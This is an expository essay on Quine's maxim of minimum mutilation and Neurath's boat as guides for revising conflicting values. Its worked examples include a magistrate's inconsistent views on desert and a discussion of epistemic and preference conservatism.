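# Minimal mutilation and Neurath's boat: revising values with as little change as possible

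## Neurath's boat and the web of belief

Minimal mutilation is the rule that someone whose views conflict with each other, or with a new discovery, should make the change that disturbs the rest of those views least. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) called this the "maxim of minimum mutilation" and meant it for beliefs, especially scientific ones. Philosophers often mention it together with Neurath's boat, an image from the Austrian social scientist Otto Neurath (1882–1945), who compared people improving their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea with no harbour to put into.

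Both ideas can also be applied to values. Someone who discovers that two of her values conflict, or that one of them rests on a mistake about the world, has to repair her value system using only her present values and beliefs. Her value system is everything she holds about what is good, better, owed or deserved, including her preferences between options. The image of the boat and the maxim of minimal mutilation answer different questions about this repair, and a person can accept either one and reject the other, even though both can sound like advice to go carefully and change little.

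### Neurath's ship

Neurath came to philosophy from economics. He studied wartime economies and, in 1919, ran the planning office of a short-lived socialist government in Bavaria. He later became one of the most combative members of the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s. He used the ship several times, first in a 1913 text on the economics of war.

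In another essay of 1913, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Neurath attacked what he called pseudorationalism, the ideal of settling every decision by reasoning and calculation alone. He thought that people usually know too little for that. When their reasons don't settle the matter, they need an "auxiliary motive" to decide, which might be a convention, some outside goal, or drawing lots. At that point, making a decision matters more than which decision it is. This applies to the ship because sailors who must replace a plank still have to choose which one.

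The best-known wording of the boat image comes from Neurath's *Anti-Spengler* (German 1921, English 1973), a polemic against Oswald Spengler, the author of *The Decline of the West*. Neurath wrote, "We must advance, even without certainty!" His sailors are "never able to start afresh from the bottom". When they take out a beam, they must replace it at once while standing on the rest of the ship. Yet with the old beams and some driftwood, "the ship can be shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction". The biographical web page *Otto Neurath, 1882--1945* reprints the passage and predicts that it will be what he is remembered for.

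Neurath required only that each step of the rebuilding leave enough of the ship in place to keep everyone afloat and give the carpenters somewhere to stand, so the crew is free to replace every original timber over time.

The 1932 version came out of a dispute with Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, about "protocol statements", the sentences in which a scientist records an observation. Carnap wanted a language whose simplest sentences would describe experience directly. Neurath denied that such clean starting material existed because, as McElvenny explains in *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language*, he held that every observation already involves some theory. So the sailors now rebuild their ship "without ever being able to dismantle it in dry-dock", and they can never select only the best components. Neurath added that vague, unanalysed words are always somewhere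 in the ship, and a crew that reduces the vagueness in one place may find more of it in another. Only metaphysics, by which he meant claims that no observation could ever check, can vanish without leaving a trace, a small departure from the 1921 version, in which every removed beam needed a substitute.

Neurath also concluded that scientists may resolve a conflict between observation and theory by rejecting the observation report. Suppose Otto is recorded as having seen a table in the room at 3:15, but an accepted theory implies that there was none. Scientists may give up the theory or strike out the record, perhaps because Otto was hallucinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Neurath Principle. Under it, any part of the ship can be replaced, including observation reports.

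Neurath's target throughout was René Descartes, who had compared the search for knowledge to pulling down a house and rebuilding it from the foundations. Not everyone has accepted Neurath's claim that we cannot start afresh. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen argued in 1968 that our ancestors must have built the first raft while swimming, and that we could jump back into the water and begin again from nothing.

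### Quine's web

Quine made the boat famous in *Word and Object* (1960) and kept returning to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he used it to insist that philosopher and scientist are in the same boat and must make their changes piece by piece while it floats. Nobody can step off and judge science from an independent point. Verhaegh (2015), in *Rafts, Boats, and Cruise Ships*, traces how slowly Quine arrived at this position, and argues that holism, the view that evidence bears on statements in groups, played a large part.

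In his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", the classic source for his holism, Quine describes our beliefs as a "man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". Beliefs about what is in front of us lie near the edge. The laws of physics and logic lie towards the middle, together with ontology, the list of things and states that a picture of the world recognises. A surprising experience creates a conflict at the edge, which we resolve by adjusting something further in. Because logic links the statements in this web of belief, changing one obliges us to look again at others.

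The reasoning behind the picture takes two steps, which Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, separates. A hypothesis H almost never implies an observation by itself. It does so only with the help of background assumptions A, about the instruments, say, or about what else is in the sky. If H and A together imply an observation O, and O fails to appear, then all that follows is

(H ∧ A) → O, ¬O, therefore ¬H ∨ ¬A.

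When a law and an assumption together lead to a false prediction, at least one of them is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's law of gravitation, in cases that looked logically alike. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the law, revised their assumption about the number of planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, they had to replace the law itself with Einstein's theory of relativity.

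Quine argued that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided we change enough elsewhere, and that "no statement is immune to revision".

Critics found this either wrong or empty. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober gives the example of a woman taking a pregnancy test. Her prediction about the result depends on assumptions about how such tests work, but it would be unreasonable for her to revise those assumptions because of the result. She would need a quite different experiment to check them. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that the thesis concerns only logic, and that she could reject the assumptions without contradicting herself, even though doing so would be silly. Adolf Grünbaum doubted that a suitable replacement for A always exists, unless we may also change what words mean. One could keep "buttermilk is highly toxic" by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but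 that would make the thesis a truism. In a 1962 letter, Quine more or less conceded this, writing that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

Late in life Quine also called his early statement "needlessly strong". He wrote that we need only consider chunks of science just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh reads this as a shift of emphasis rather than a retreat. Either way, the concession makes the web easier to apply to an ordinary conflict of values, where a person can usually name the few commitments involved without questioning her whole outlook.

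### The maxim of minimum mutilation

If logic permits many repairs and most of them are silly, something other than logic must guide the choice. Quine gives that role to the maxim of minimum mutilation in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). William James had already described the idea in *Pragmatism* (1907). When a new experience strains someone's old opinions, James wrote, he keeps as many of them as he can and adopts whichever new idea he can add with the least disturbance. Quine had similarly written in "Two Dogmas" that we have a natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible, so an odd experience on Elm Street leads us to revise our beliefs about the houses there and leave physics alone.

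James's remark and Quine's of 1951 describe what people do. The 1970 maxim is advice, and deriving it from those descriptions takes a further argument, since people have many natural tendencies that nobody would recommend. Neither the web nor the boat metaphor provides that argument.

Quine used the maxim mainly to explain why we hardly ever revise logic, even though logic has no special immunity to revision. Every belief reached by inference depends on the rules of inference. If one of those rules changes, all such beliefs need checking again, a result Quine called a "devastatingly widespread unfixing of truth values". Revising logic is therefore nearly always a larger change than some other revision that would remove the same conflict, and anyone who follows the maxim will try the smaller one first. Still, Quine took seriously a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law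 of excluded middle (every statement is either true or not true), and he saw no difference in principle between such a step and Einstein's replacement of Newton.

Quine never treated the maxim of minimum mutilation as the only consideration. *Resolving Quine's Conflict* by Bryant lists others that Quine named, including simplicity, clarity, convenience, beauty and familiarity, and shows that he was willing to trade them off. For example, mathematicians accept irrational numbers because they simplify calculation, even though this adds to the number of objects. Bryant also makes the fair complaint that Quine does not explain how to weigh the criteria or why we should use them. Familiarity looks especially close to minimum mutilation, and Quine considered its loss a more serious objection to unorthodox logics than the loss of simplicity.

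A further difficulty, which Quine admitted, is that following the maxim requires telling a larger change from a smaller one. He tried several times to make this notion exact, as Verhaegh recounts, but by 1995 he had given up: "No general calibration of either conservatism or simplicity is known". This hardly matters when one option is to revise logic, since almost any rival change is plainly smaller, but it matters a great deal when choosing between two revisions of roughly equal reach.

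### From beliefs to values

Quine used the web to describe beliefs, and he thought ethics was less firmly anchored in observation than science. Applying his ideas to values requires a few definitions. A value system is *consistent* if a person could hold all of it at once without contradicting herself. A *preference ordering* ranks options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It covers every pair of options, and it is transitive: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A *revision* is any change in a person's value system, usually made to remove a conflict. Logicians have a standard account of belief revision, AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.

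A small case shows how these fit together. Suppose a student prefers teaching to nursing, nursing to law, and law to teaching. Her preferences run in a circle, so no ordering contains all of them. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank three careers. Three of the six require her to reverse one preference:

- teaching, nursing, law
- nursing, law, teaching
- law, teaching, nursing

The other three require her to reverse two. If we measure change by counting reversals, which is only one possible measure, the maxim excludes these three and leaves the first three tied. Neurath's image leaves all six rankings open to her, so long as she keeps enough of her other values fixed to think the matter through. If her reasons are not enough to decide on one, Neurath would have let her draw lots.

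The difference between the maxim and the boat is clearer over a series of revisions. A person starts with value system V₀ and revises it to V₁, then V₂, and so on up to Vₙ. The maxim applies to one step at a time: she should move from her current system to the nearest one that removes the conflict. The boat concerns the whole series. Each system has to keep enough of the previous one to support the change, but Vₙ may have nothing in common with V₀. This can happen even if she always takes the smallest possible step. For example, three swaps of neighbouring items can reverse a ranking of three options.

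Neurath's boat limits how much can be replaced at once, since sailors who tear out too much will drown, but it doesn't favour smaller changes within that limit. Replacing five planks is then no worse than replacing one, and may be much better if all five are rotten. Consider a man brought up on a strict code of family honour who comes to care more about fairness. He has no neutral ground from which to judge the code, and he knows it. He relies on his sense of fairness, his affection for his sisters and his ordinary factual beliefs, and rejects most of the code within a week. Neurath's sailors could make a change like this, but it ignores the maxim of minimal mutilation, because a narrower exception for his sisters would have removed the conflict that troubled him.

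It is just as coherent to accept the maxim of minimal mutilation and reject Neurath's picture. A believer may hold that a few moral truths are certain and beyond revision, which is the kind of foundation Neurath denied, and still change what she has built on them as little as she can. Lorenzen's swimmer, who thinks a fresh start is possible, could also adopt the maxim and treat a fresh start as the last option to try because it is the largest revision.

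## What can force a value to change, and which repairs to list

Scientists revise their beliefs when an observation contradicts a prediction. It is less clear what could make someone revise a value. No instrument can measure whether promises matter, and someone can hold a cruel value for a lifetime without it leading to a failed prediction. Yet people do change their values, often reluctantly, so something must put pressure on them to do so. Philosophers have looked for that pressure in feelings, practical results, facts about human beings, and contradictions within the value system.

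### Quine's doubts about ethics

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, his only essay devoted to ethics, traced all values back to pleasure and pain. As Alican (2021) explains in *Quine on Ethics*, Quine held that people are born with likes and dislikes and learn which events lead to the things they like. Over time, they come to value for their own sake things they first wanted only as means. Moral values develop in the same way as a taste for peanut brittle (Quine's example), but they are also social, since some concern other people's welfare and others concern the practices of one's group. Because families and communities train their children differently, moral values come into conflict, sometimes within one person.

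Quine thought that someone facing such a conflict was worse off than a scientist with a failed prediction. He called this the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. A scientist can check a prediction against the course of nature, which doesn't depend on the theory. We can observe an act too, but we have only our moral standards to judge whether it was wrong, and those standards may be what is in doubt. Science therefore keeps some claim to truth as correspondence with the world, while ethics has only coherence, the fit of our moral judgments with one another.

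In *Quine, Flanagan e a base metodológica da ética*, Machado retells an example from the philosopher Roger Gibson, who defended Quine on this point. Two scientists disagree about whether a container holds acid. One dips litmus paper into it, and the paper turns red, which settles the dispute. Two people who disagree about whether an act was immoral may agree about which kinds of act are immoral but disagree about which kind this one was, or they may agree about its kind but disagree about whether acts of that kind are immoral. Gibson held that nature settles neither dispute. This seems too strong where people disagree only about what kind of act it was. Whether a remark was a lie, for instance, depends partly on what the speaker knew, and a letter in a drawer might show that. Gibson's claim is more plausible for disputes about whether lying is wrong, which no such letter could settle.

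### Feelings of obligation

Morton White, a colleague of Quine's at Harvard, thought ethics does have a counterpart to observation. He put moral principles into the web of belief alongside descriptive statements, and counted feelings of obligation, together with sensations, as the experience the web has to fit.

*Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) sets out White's main example. A woman has ended a pregnancy. She accepts that nobody ought to kill a human being, that a living fetus in the womb is a human being, and that she took the life of one. It follows that she did something she ought not to have done, but she doesn't feel that she did. White compared her to a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red but sees green. She can give up the moral principle, one of the descriptive statements, or even the law of logic that connects them. White didn't consider feelings infallible,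 so she can also dismiss the feeling, as the scientist can dismiss the colour he saw.

One surprising item on this list is White's claim that people have a right to change their description of an act because of how they judge it morally. This fits Quine's web, but it also clearly allows wishful thinking. For example, a man who feels no guilt about claiming a dinner as an expense may too easily conclude that it was a business dinner.

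Quine replied in 1986 that feelings can't take the place of observations. An observation sentence such as "It's raining" gets the same verdict from everyone present who speaks the language, but "That's outrageous" does not. Perhaps everyone would say it on seeing someone steal a wreath, but in most cases the verdict depends on background information that other witnesses lack. White answered that the difference is one of degree. Scientists who say "That's green" because an instrument has detected a certain wavelength also rely on information that most people don't have.

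Sinclair thinks Quine and White are each partly right. He points out that Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend on theory to some extent, so Quine can't exclude moral ones on that ground alone. But the feelings of obligation White appeals to depend on too many other beliefs to serve as a basic check. Sinclair's own candidate is "That's bad", which a small child can largely learn to use from a parent's reactions to what is happening. This is a weak candidate, because a child who learns the phrase this way learns what her parents call bad. If the whole community agrees about what is bad, that may show only that the parents were all trained alike, whereas agreement that it's raining is explained in large part by the rain.

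Quine and White were arguing about objectivity, whether ethics has checks that different people can share. A person revising her own values needs only something she can't change at will, so that she can't keep every value she has simply by deciding to. Feelings are often like this. The woman in White's example can't make herself feel guilty by going through the argument again, and as long as the feeling stays away she has a problem to solve. Alican objects that feelings aren't open to public inspection. That is true, and it gives other people a good reason not to treat her feeling as settling the matter, but she is still in conflict with herself.

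### Practical results and observed facts

In 1982, Owen Flanagan attacked Quine's contrast between science and ethics by arguing that science is no better off. If statements can be tested against experience only as a group, as Quine had taught, then scientists too are only fitting statements together, and Quine was wrong to treat reliance on coherence as peculiar to ethics. Gibson replied in 1988 that this exaggerated Quine's holism. Quine held that observation sentences have empirical content individually, and he compared observation to a tug that tows the boat of theory. Gibson seems right about this. Oyedola and Oyedola (2012), in *On Gibson’s Defence of Quinean Ethics*, agree with him but add that a bad argument against the infirmity of ethics doesn't prove that ethics is infirm. Gibson himself admitted only that he didn't know what an account putting ethics level with science would look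 like.

Flanagan also proposed that practice could do for ethics what observation does for science. People can test a theory of the good life by living according to it and seeing how well it works. Gibson answered that "works" means "brings about the ends we want", so this tests only what we value as a means. Quine had already accepted that people could settle some moral disagreements by tracing a value back to the end it serves, but he thought some ultimate ends would always remain "unreduced, and so unjustified".

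Even with that limit, practice can put a lot of pressure on a value system, because many values are partly means to other ends. A father might be strict because he believes that strictness makes children honest. If he discovers that his children have become skilled liars, he has a reason to give up the strictness, but only if he still cares about honesty. If he had valued strictness purely for itself, the discovery would have given him no reason to change.

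Facts can also count against values more directly. Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, gives this example:

- Our gardener is always morally faultless.
- To kill a human being is always morally wrong.
- Therefore, the gardener has not killed the cook.

The first two statements are moral and the third is factual. If we see the gardener kill the cook, we know that at least one of the moral statements is false, but not which one. Astronomers are in the same logical situation when a planet strays from its predicted path.

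Müller also concludes that if we are sure enough of both moral statements, we can infer that the detective who accuses the gardener has made a mistake somewhere. The inference is valid, and people do reason this way about their friends. How far to take it depends on the evidence, and most of us would give up the gardener's faultlessness long before the rule against killing. Müller also describes a pacifist who believes that every violent situation has a peaceful way out. When one peaceful proposal fails, she looks for another, much as a physicist faced with an apparent loss of energy looks for a form of energy he has overlooked. A single failure refutes neither principle, but Müller adds that either person might do well to give up the principle if it repeatedly prevented a fruitful response.

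### Criticism from inside an ethical outlook

Quine regretted that we can judge acts only by our own moral standards. Some later philosophers accepted this without regret and used Neurath's boat to explain why it still allows real criticism.

John McDowell applies Neurath's image to ethics in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He asks us to imagine a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf may know that wolves need to hunt in packs, but it can now ask why it should join the hunt when it could lie around and take a share of the meat. The fact about what wolves need doesn't answer that question. McDowell thinks the same is true of human beings, and that facts about our species, stated without any ethical colouring, will not prove to a sceptic that he should be just. Someone with a decent upbringing has learned to see certain things as reasons. When she wonders whether they really are reasons, she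 is like Neurath's sailors, because she has to use other reasons that she learned in the same way.

Rosalind Hursthouse took up the method in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) and gave facts about human beings a larger part. She tests whether the character traits we call virtues deserve the name by asking whether they help people to survive, raise the next generation, enjoy life in characteristically human ways, and live well together in groups. She doesn't claim that a neutral observer could carry out the test, because people's ethical outlook affects what they count as living well. But their outlook doesn't fix the result in advance. Hursthouse considers the idea that a perfectly good person would care about everyone impartially, with no special attachment to her own family. Someone attracted to this idea has to ask whether people without such attachments could bring up children or hold a community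 together. If they couldn't, that would count against a value that had seemed admirable.

Michele Moody-Adams, another of Quine's critics, thought the pressure to change a value came from how people understand themselves. According to Alican, she held that moral argument gets its force from self-scrutiny. Alican objects that examining oneself is nothing like looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The objection is fair if the aim is to make ethics resemble science, but McDowell and Hursthouse don't have that aim.

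They accept that their method may fail to change an outlook that is thoroughly bad but coherent, since someone criticising it from inside may find no conflict to resolve. A gangster whose loyalty, pride and contempt for outsiders support each other could examine his values one by one and keep them all. In practice, few outlooks are this coherent. The man who rejected his family's code of honour could do so because it conflicted with other values he held.

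### Writing the conflict down

Whatever caused the conflict, a person can begin to resolve it by writing down a short set of statements that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were removed. Logicians call this a minimal inconsistent set. Since the conflict depends on every statement in the set, each one is a possible place to make a repair.

Suppose that Ruth, a magistrate, has spent twenty years sentencing people who, in her view, had it coming. Then she reads about the causes of crime. She becomes convinced that what people do comes from their genes, their upbringing and their circumstances, and that nobody is the original author of all that. She also believes, and always has, that it is unjust to make someone suffer for what did not ultimately come from them. Ruth now holds four views:

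1. Wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did.
2. Nobody deserves to suffer for an act of which they were not the ultimate source.
3. Nobody is the ultimate source of any act.
4. There are wrongdoers.

To see the contradiction, write W(x, a) for "x did a, and a was wrong", D(x, a) for "x deserves to suffer for a", and U(x, a) for "x was the ultimate source of a". The four statements become:

(1) for every x and a, W(x, a) → D(x, a)

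(2) for every x and a, ¬U(x, a) → ¬D(x, a)

(3) for every x and a, ¬U(x, a)

(4) for some x and a, W(x, a)

By (4) there is at least one wrongdoer, say a burglar. By (1) he deserves to suffer for the burglary. By (3) he was not its ultimate source, so by (2) he does not deserve to suffer for it. Ruth is committed to saying both that he deserves it and that he doesn't.

Statement (4) is easy to leave out because it seems too obvious to mention, but without it the other three are consistent, since (1) would then apply to nobody. Ruth can test her list by removing each statement in turn and trying to describe a world in which the rest are true. If she can't, the rest already contradict each other and the removed statement doesn't belong on the list. For example, if she had added "Prisons are overcrowded", she could remove it and the rest would still contradict each other.

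The first two statements are values, and the third is a claim about how the world works. The fourth is mixed, because calling someone a wrongdoer both reports what he did and condemns it. As in the gardener's case, values conflict with a fact, and Ruth can notice the conflict without any special feeling.

All this assumes that moral statements can be true or false. Some readers think Quine denied this, including Folke Tersman in an article also called *Quine on Ethics* (1998), while Alican finds that the texts favour neither side. Someone who denies that moral statements can be true or false can still use the method by replacing "cannot all be true" with "cannot all be accepted without contradicting oneself", but must then explain what it means for attitudes to contradict each other. Ruth's difficulty in passing sentence is much the same on either view.

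### Dropping a statement

Ruth can restore consistency by dropping any one of the four. But the other three imply that the one she dropped is false, and in most cases they imply something stronger, so she can't stay neutral about it if she keeps them and works out their consequences.

| Statement dropped | What the other three imply |
|---|---|
| (1) Wrongdoers deserve to suffer | There are wrongdoers, and none of them deserves to suffer for what they did |
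| (2) No desert without an ultimate source | Wrongdoers deserve to suffer for acts of which they were not the ultimate source |
| (3) Nobody is an ultimate source | Every wrongdoer is the ultimate source of the wrong they did |
| (4) There are wrongdoers | Nobody has ever done wrong |

Each repair drops exactly one statement. There are fifteen ways to drop one or more of the four, and all of them remove the contradiction. If we apply the maxim of minimal mutilation by counting dropped statements, it rules out the eleven that drop two or more and leaves the other four tied. The student with circular career preferences ended up in a similar position.

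The tie is suspicious because the four repairs are so different. If Ruth drops (4), she has to believe that no burglar, torturer or swindler ever did anything wrong. She still holds (1), but it no longer applies to anyone. She therefore loses the belief that any actual person deserves to suffer, just as she would by dropping (1), but a count of dropped statements doesn't include that loss.

The count also depends on how she writes her views down. Suppose she had combined (1) and (4) into the single sentence "There are wrongdoers, and they deserve to suffer for what they did." Giving up both halves would then have counted as giving up one statement instead of two, even though her values would be the same. To choose between the four repairs, she has to consider how much each statement matters to the rest of what she believes and values.

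White also listed the option of giving up a law of logic. Ruth could in principle reject the step from "all wrongdoers deserve to suffer" to "this wrongdoer deserves to suffer". But for the reason Quine gave, this would be a far larger change than any of the other options.

### Rewording a statement

So far Ruth has treated each statement as something to keep or throw away. People in her position more often try to change the wording, hoping to keep what mattered in the old value and lose only the part that caused the trouble. At least five such repairs belong on her list:

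- **(1a)** Wrongdoers deserve blame for what they did.
- **(1b)** Wrongdoers who were the ultimate source of what they did deserve to suffer for it.
- **(2a)** Nobody deserves to suffer for an act that they did not choose.
- **(3a)** Nobody is the ultimate source of their own character.
- **(4a)** There are people who do serious harm.

Each of these replaces the statement with the same number and leaves the other three unchanged. She then has to check for a contradiction again, because a rewording may not remove it. For example, the weaker claim that only *some* wrongdoers deserve to suffer still contradicts (2) and (3), and so does the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer only a little.

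All five repairs on the list work, though some only on a condition. With (1a), Ruth has to deny that deserving blame includes deserving the pain of being blamed. Otherwise the contradiction returns. With (2a), the burglar can deserve to suffer as long as he chose to break in, whatever made him the sort of person who would. With (3a), she has to believe that a person can be the ultimate source of an act without being the ultimate source of the character it came from, which many people find hard to make sense of. With (4a), she still believes that people do harm but stops calling them wrongdoers.

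(1b) has a different drawback. Since Ruth still believes (3), she believes that (1b) applies to nobody, so for every burglar who comes before her, the result is the same as if she had dropped (1) completely. (1b) looks like the most conservative repair because it follows from (1), so in adopting it she gives up some commitments and takes on no new ones.

She should also ask whether she used "ultimate source" in the same sense in (2) and (3). Perhaps in (2) she only meant that an act should come from the person's own choice, and in (3) that nobody creates himself from nothing. If so, (2a) is a clearer statement of what she already believed, and her values were never in conflict. If she meant the same thing both times, (2a) is a change in her values, and she should admit that to herself.

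It can be hard to tell whether someone has reworded a value or replaced it with a different one under the same name. Quine discussed a similar case in his *Replies* (1968), in answer to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. People in a superstitious community might learn "demonic possession" simply as the name for epileptic fits. Later they learn a theory about demons, and later still that the theory is false. They could then say that there is no demonic possession, even though they have all seen the fits, or they could keep using the phrase for the fits and forget about the demons. Quine thought that a word can stay intelligible through such changes as long as they are gradual, and he used Neurath's ship to make the point.

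"Deserve" could also change its meaning, as a word does in Grünbaum's buttermilk example. Ruth might keep saying that burglars deserve prison but come to mean only that prison deters burglary. She would then have kept the sentence but given up the value it used to express. So before she compares the repairs, she needs to write beside each one what she would now believe about an actual burglar. Even then, some rewordings may turn out to have been made only to escape this one conflict.

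## Whether holding a value is a reason to keep it

Ruth, the magistrate, has believed for twenty years that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Several of the repairs on her list would remove most or all of that conviction, and she may feel that having held it for so long counts in its favour. Philosophers have mostly discussed this idea as it applies to beliefs, where they call it epistemic conservatism, the view that already holding a belief gives some justification for keeping it. If nothing similar is true of values, the maxim of minimal mutilation loses its most direct support, since Ruth would be protecting her values only because she already holds them.

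### Three conservative claims

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, the philosopher Hamid Vahid separates three claims that often go under the same name:

- *Generation conservatism*: holding a belief gives it some measure of justification.
- *Perseverance conservatism*: a person may keep a belief as long as she has no special reason to give it up.
- *Differential conservatism*: a person may keep a belief after learning of a rival that the evidence supports equally well.

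Roderick Chisholm defended generation conservatism, and *The virtues of epistemic conservatism* (McCain 2008) offers a repaired version. Gilbert Harman holds perseverance conservatism in *Change in View* (1986). Lawrence Sklar argued for differential conservatism in 1975 and rejected generation conservatism as too strong.

Under generation conservatism, Ruth's conviction about desert has a little justification just because she holds it, and she can weigh that against the case for dropping it. Perseverance conservatism only lets her keep the conviction until she has a special reason not to, and a contradiction seems to be such a reason. It gives her no extra justification to weigh against the contradiction. Differential conservatism would help her if she came across a theory of punishment exactly as good as her own and had to decide whether to switch.

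Differential conservatism becomes harder to accept as the rivals to a belief multiply. Suppose a doctor explains a patient's symptoms by one disease and then learns that another would explain them equally well. Vahid thinks this should make her wonder whether she has misjudged the evidence. After a third and a fourth candidate, she ought to be much less sure of her original diagnosis, yet differential conservatism lets her hold it as confidently as before.

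McCain disagrees with Sklar here. On his version, a person loses her justification for a belief if she has better reasons for its denial, or if her reasons are equally good on both sides and the denial fits her other beliefs at least as well. A detective with equal evidence against two suspects therefore has to suspend judgement, even if he settled on one of them first.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

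Harman drew on experiments in social psychology. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates in all. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Later, the experimenters explained that they had assigned the results at random beforehand.

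Participants understood and accepted this explanation, but the false results still affected their ratings of their own ability and their predictions of their future performance. In the second experiment, observers watched and overheard both the feedback and the explanation, and Ross and colleagues found that the observers' impressions of the participants persisted too. A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed how such impressions survive, generally removed the mistaken self-assessments.

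Harman used these results to compare two theories of when people may keep a belief. The foundations theory requires a reason for every belief a person keeps, while the coherence theory requires a reason only for giving one up. People seldom keep track of why they formed their beliefs, so the foundations theory would require them to give up most of them. Harman found that absurd and concluded that it is not necessarily irrational to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it.

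Harman allowed an important exception, called positive undermining, under which a person should give up a belief once she positively believes that her reasons for it were no good. David Godden argues in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) that the debriefing experiments fall under this exception, so the participants were wrong to keep their beliefs even on Harman's own coherence theory. Godden seems right about the experiments, since the participants had just heard that their scores meant nothing. Harman's defence suits someone who no longer knows where a belief came from.

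These participants held mistaken beliefs about ability, so the experiments are at best indirect evidence about values. But feelings can linger too. In doctoral research at Saarland University, Miketta found that the effects of threats to participants' self-image lasted a day or longer despite debriefing. In other experiments, a well-regarded debriefing method did not repair the mood of participants who had believed that the other players excluded them from a virtual ball game. This should make Ruth wary of treating a feeling as proof that a value is sound. If she still feels a value's pull after losing her grounds for it, the feeling may only be left over from when she had them.

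### A principle for preferences

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, extends conservatism to preferences. Write A ≻ B for a person's preference for A over B. His principle, in slightly different words, has two parts:

- If S holds A ≻ B, and A ≻ B is consistent with S's preferences, then S is justified in keeping it, and remains so until S has a defeater for it.
- S has a defeater for A ≻ B if S has better reasons not to hold it than to hold it, or has equally good reasons either way, and not holding it is consistent with S's preferences.

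The last clause is ambiguous, but it makes sense only if it applies to ties. In Grüne-Yanoff's own example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one, so she also prefers the Afghan to the Chinese. Then she samples both menus and comes to prefer the Chinese to the Afghan, although her other two preferences still imply the opposite. If every defeater had to be consistent with the rest of her preferences, nothing she tasted could count against her old preference for the Afghan over the Chinese.

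Taken literally, the principle does not apply to anyone whose preferences already conflict. Each of the student's circular career preferences is inconsistent with the other two taken together, so the principle would not justify her in keeping any of them. Grüne-Yanoff wants to guide people in her position, so he presumably means consistency with the preferences she will end up with.

The diner has three ways to accommodate her new preference:

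- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, which keeps her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, which keeps her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, which keeps neither

Grüne-Yanoff rules out the ranking that keeps neither, unless she has a further defeater. In his example, the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve much the same food, so whatever made her prefer the Chinese to the Afghan is also a reason to prefer the Chinese to the Bangladeshi. He thinks the most coherent ranking is now Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, but this seems to be a slip. The chef gives her no reason to stop preferring Afghan to Bangladeshi, so by Grüne-Yanoff's own principle she may keep that preference, and the ranking should be Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi.

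The gap between the principle and the maxim of minimal mutilation is larger. Under the principle, a person is *justified* in keeping her preference, but Grüne-Yanoff takes it to *mandate* that she make no unnecessary changes. To turn this permission into a requirement, he has to show that unnecessary changes do some harm. Two of his reasons, the effort of changing and the part stable preferences play in planning and personal identity, concern the advantages of stability. His remaining reason bears on whether an old preference is likely to be a good one.

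### Preferences as stored reasoning

Grüne-Yanoff describes preferences as "accumulated capital" from past reasoning. People often forget why they came to prefer one thing to another, and the preference then serves as a reminder that they once worked it out.

Suppose that early in her career Ruth spent a winter deciding whether community sentences were better than short prison terms. She read the research, talked to probation officers and visited two prisons. Fifteen years later she still prefers community sentences, but when a colleague asks her why, she can't recall a single finding. If she dropped the preference for that reason, she would have to repeat the work or decide again with less information than she had then. Since nothing she has learned since counts against her old conclusion, it is probably a better guide than a fresh guess.

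This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Grüne-Yanoff's condition for defeat. Ruth can state no reasons for or against community sentences. If having no reasons on either side counts as a tie, she may well have a defeater, and the principle fails to protect the kind of preference the argument was about. The obvious reply is that she does have a reason, because she knows she once thought the question through. But then she is justified by this knowledge, not by merely having the preference.

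A simple model shows how much depends on it. Take a preference whose origin someone has forgotten. Let *g* be the chance that it came from careful thought, and *h* the chance that careful thought ranks two options correctly. Let *b* be the chance that a preference she merely absorbed, from parents or colleagues or advertising, ranks them correctly. The chance that her preference is correct is then

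gh + (1 − g)b.

With the invented values g = 0.3, h = 0.8 and b = 0.5, this comes to 0.59, slightly better than a coin toss. If she absorbed her preferences from prejudiced people, so that b = 0.3, it falls to 0.45, and she would do better to reverse the preference than to keep it. The model also assumes that preferences can be correct or incorrect, which is plausible for sentencing policy but makes little sense for taste in restaurants.

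### Justification from nothing

In the early 1980s Richard Foley raised two objections to generation conservatism, the idea that believing something helps to justify it. The first is that it makes unjustified beliefs justified too easily. Someone whose evidence is too weak should suspend judgement, but under generation conservatism she could gain a justification just by forming the belief. The second is that someone who already has good evidence could strengthen her justification merely by making up her mind.

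In one of Foley's cases, a woman believes a hypothesis although it would be more reasonable for her to believe the opposite. Vahid replies that generation conservatism does not apply if she has better reasons for the opposite, and that if she has no reasons either way, Foley cannot call the opposite more reasonable. The reply deals with that case, but it still lets a woman with no evidence justify a belief just by holding it.

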